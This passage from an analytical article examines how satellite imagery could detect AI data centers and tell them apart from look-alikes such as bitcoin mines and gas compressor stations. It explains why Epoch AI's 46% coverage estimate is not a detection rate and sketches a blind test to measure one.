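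A second check with 99% specificity would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100 if its errors were independent of the first check's. In practice it would remove fewer, because a building that resembles a data center in one image is likely to resemble one in the next. For example, a factory with rows of rooftop chillers could pass both the optical and the thermal check.

The first stage works best for large new campuses. Ajman's planned footprint of 100,000 square meters would cover 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, while a 2,000-square-meter building for 10 MW would cover 20. A filter that ignored anything under five hectares to limit alarms would discard the smaller site. Land clearing also can't reveal a data center in an existing building. FAS notes that smaller data centers are often in such buildings, and Helios, in Texas, took over a bitcoin mine.

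Automating the later stages would save analysts' time, but FAS describes automated data center detection as mostly conceptual so far.

### Remote sites and their look-alikes

A data center far from any town should be easier to find because fewer nearby buildings could be mistaken for it. In a region with 1,000 industrial buildings, a detector with 99% specificity would raise about ten false alarms, few enough to check by hand.

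A remote site is more likely to need its own power plant, so an analyst could also look for turbines and a gas pipeline. Landsat's free night images might show the stacks.

Many other remote industrial sites also have power plants or turbines. A mine may generate its own electricity, but its pits and waste heaps usually distinguish it from a data center. Gas compressor stations are harder to tell apart because they have turbines, hot stacks and banks of coolers, much like the Golden Pass plant on a smaller scale. The best clue is that they lack a large hall with enough cooling equipment for thousands of chips.

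Bitcoin mines are the hardest sites to tell apart from AI data centers, since they differ mainly in purpose. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on three continents in August 2026. The mine thought to be shown in SatVu's Rockdale image uses about as much electricity as 300,000 homes, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image shows warm chillers and transformers, which an analyst would also look for at an AI data center.

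Backup generators may help distinguish an AI data center from a bitcoin mine, because a mine can stop during a power cut and usually has little need for them. But some AI sites also have few or no diesel generators, and Colossus 1 appears to rely on batteries. A mine can also become an AI data center without much change outside. An analyst who correctly identifies a site as a bitcoin mine this year would therefore have to check it again next year, and it might take an inspection or documents to settle the question.

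### Why 46% coverage is not a detection rate

For December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the capacity of the sites in the database with the total capacity of the AI chips that manufacturers have sold.

Epoch AI found most of the sites through news and documents, so its 46% figure doesn't measure how many data centers satellites can find. It mainly measures how much public information exists and how much of it the researchers have worked through. It is also a share of capacity, not of sites, so a few huge campuses can raise it a great deal. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and it tripled in about a year without any comparable improvement in satellites.

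The other 54% is not hidden either. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It says that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Coverage is also uneven between countries. Only three of the 86 sites in GLOBAÏA's *The Build-out* (2026), which maps Epoch AI's data, are in China.

Records of chip ownership give a better idea of how much computing could be at unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. At the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, a million chips would need about 2 GW of IT power. A single site of that size would be very hard to miss, but 200 sites of 10 MW each would be at the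 limit of what satellites can reveal.

Measuring the true detection rate would require a blind test. One team could use permits to list every data center above 10 MW in a state, while another searched satellite images of the state without seeing the list. Suppose the first team lists 50 sites and the second finds 40, including 30 on the list. The image search has detected 30 of the 50 listed sites, or 60%. If the two methods are independent, the state has about 50 × 40 ÷ 30 = 67 such data centers, including some that neither team found.

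The true total would probably be higher, because both methods are more likely to find large sites and miss small ones. The result also might not apply abroad. In China, substations are often indoors, so analysts who learned to recognize American sites would have one less feature to look for.
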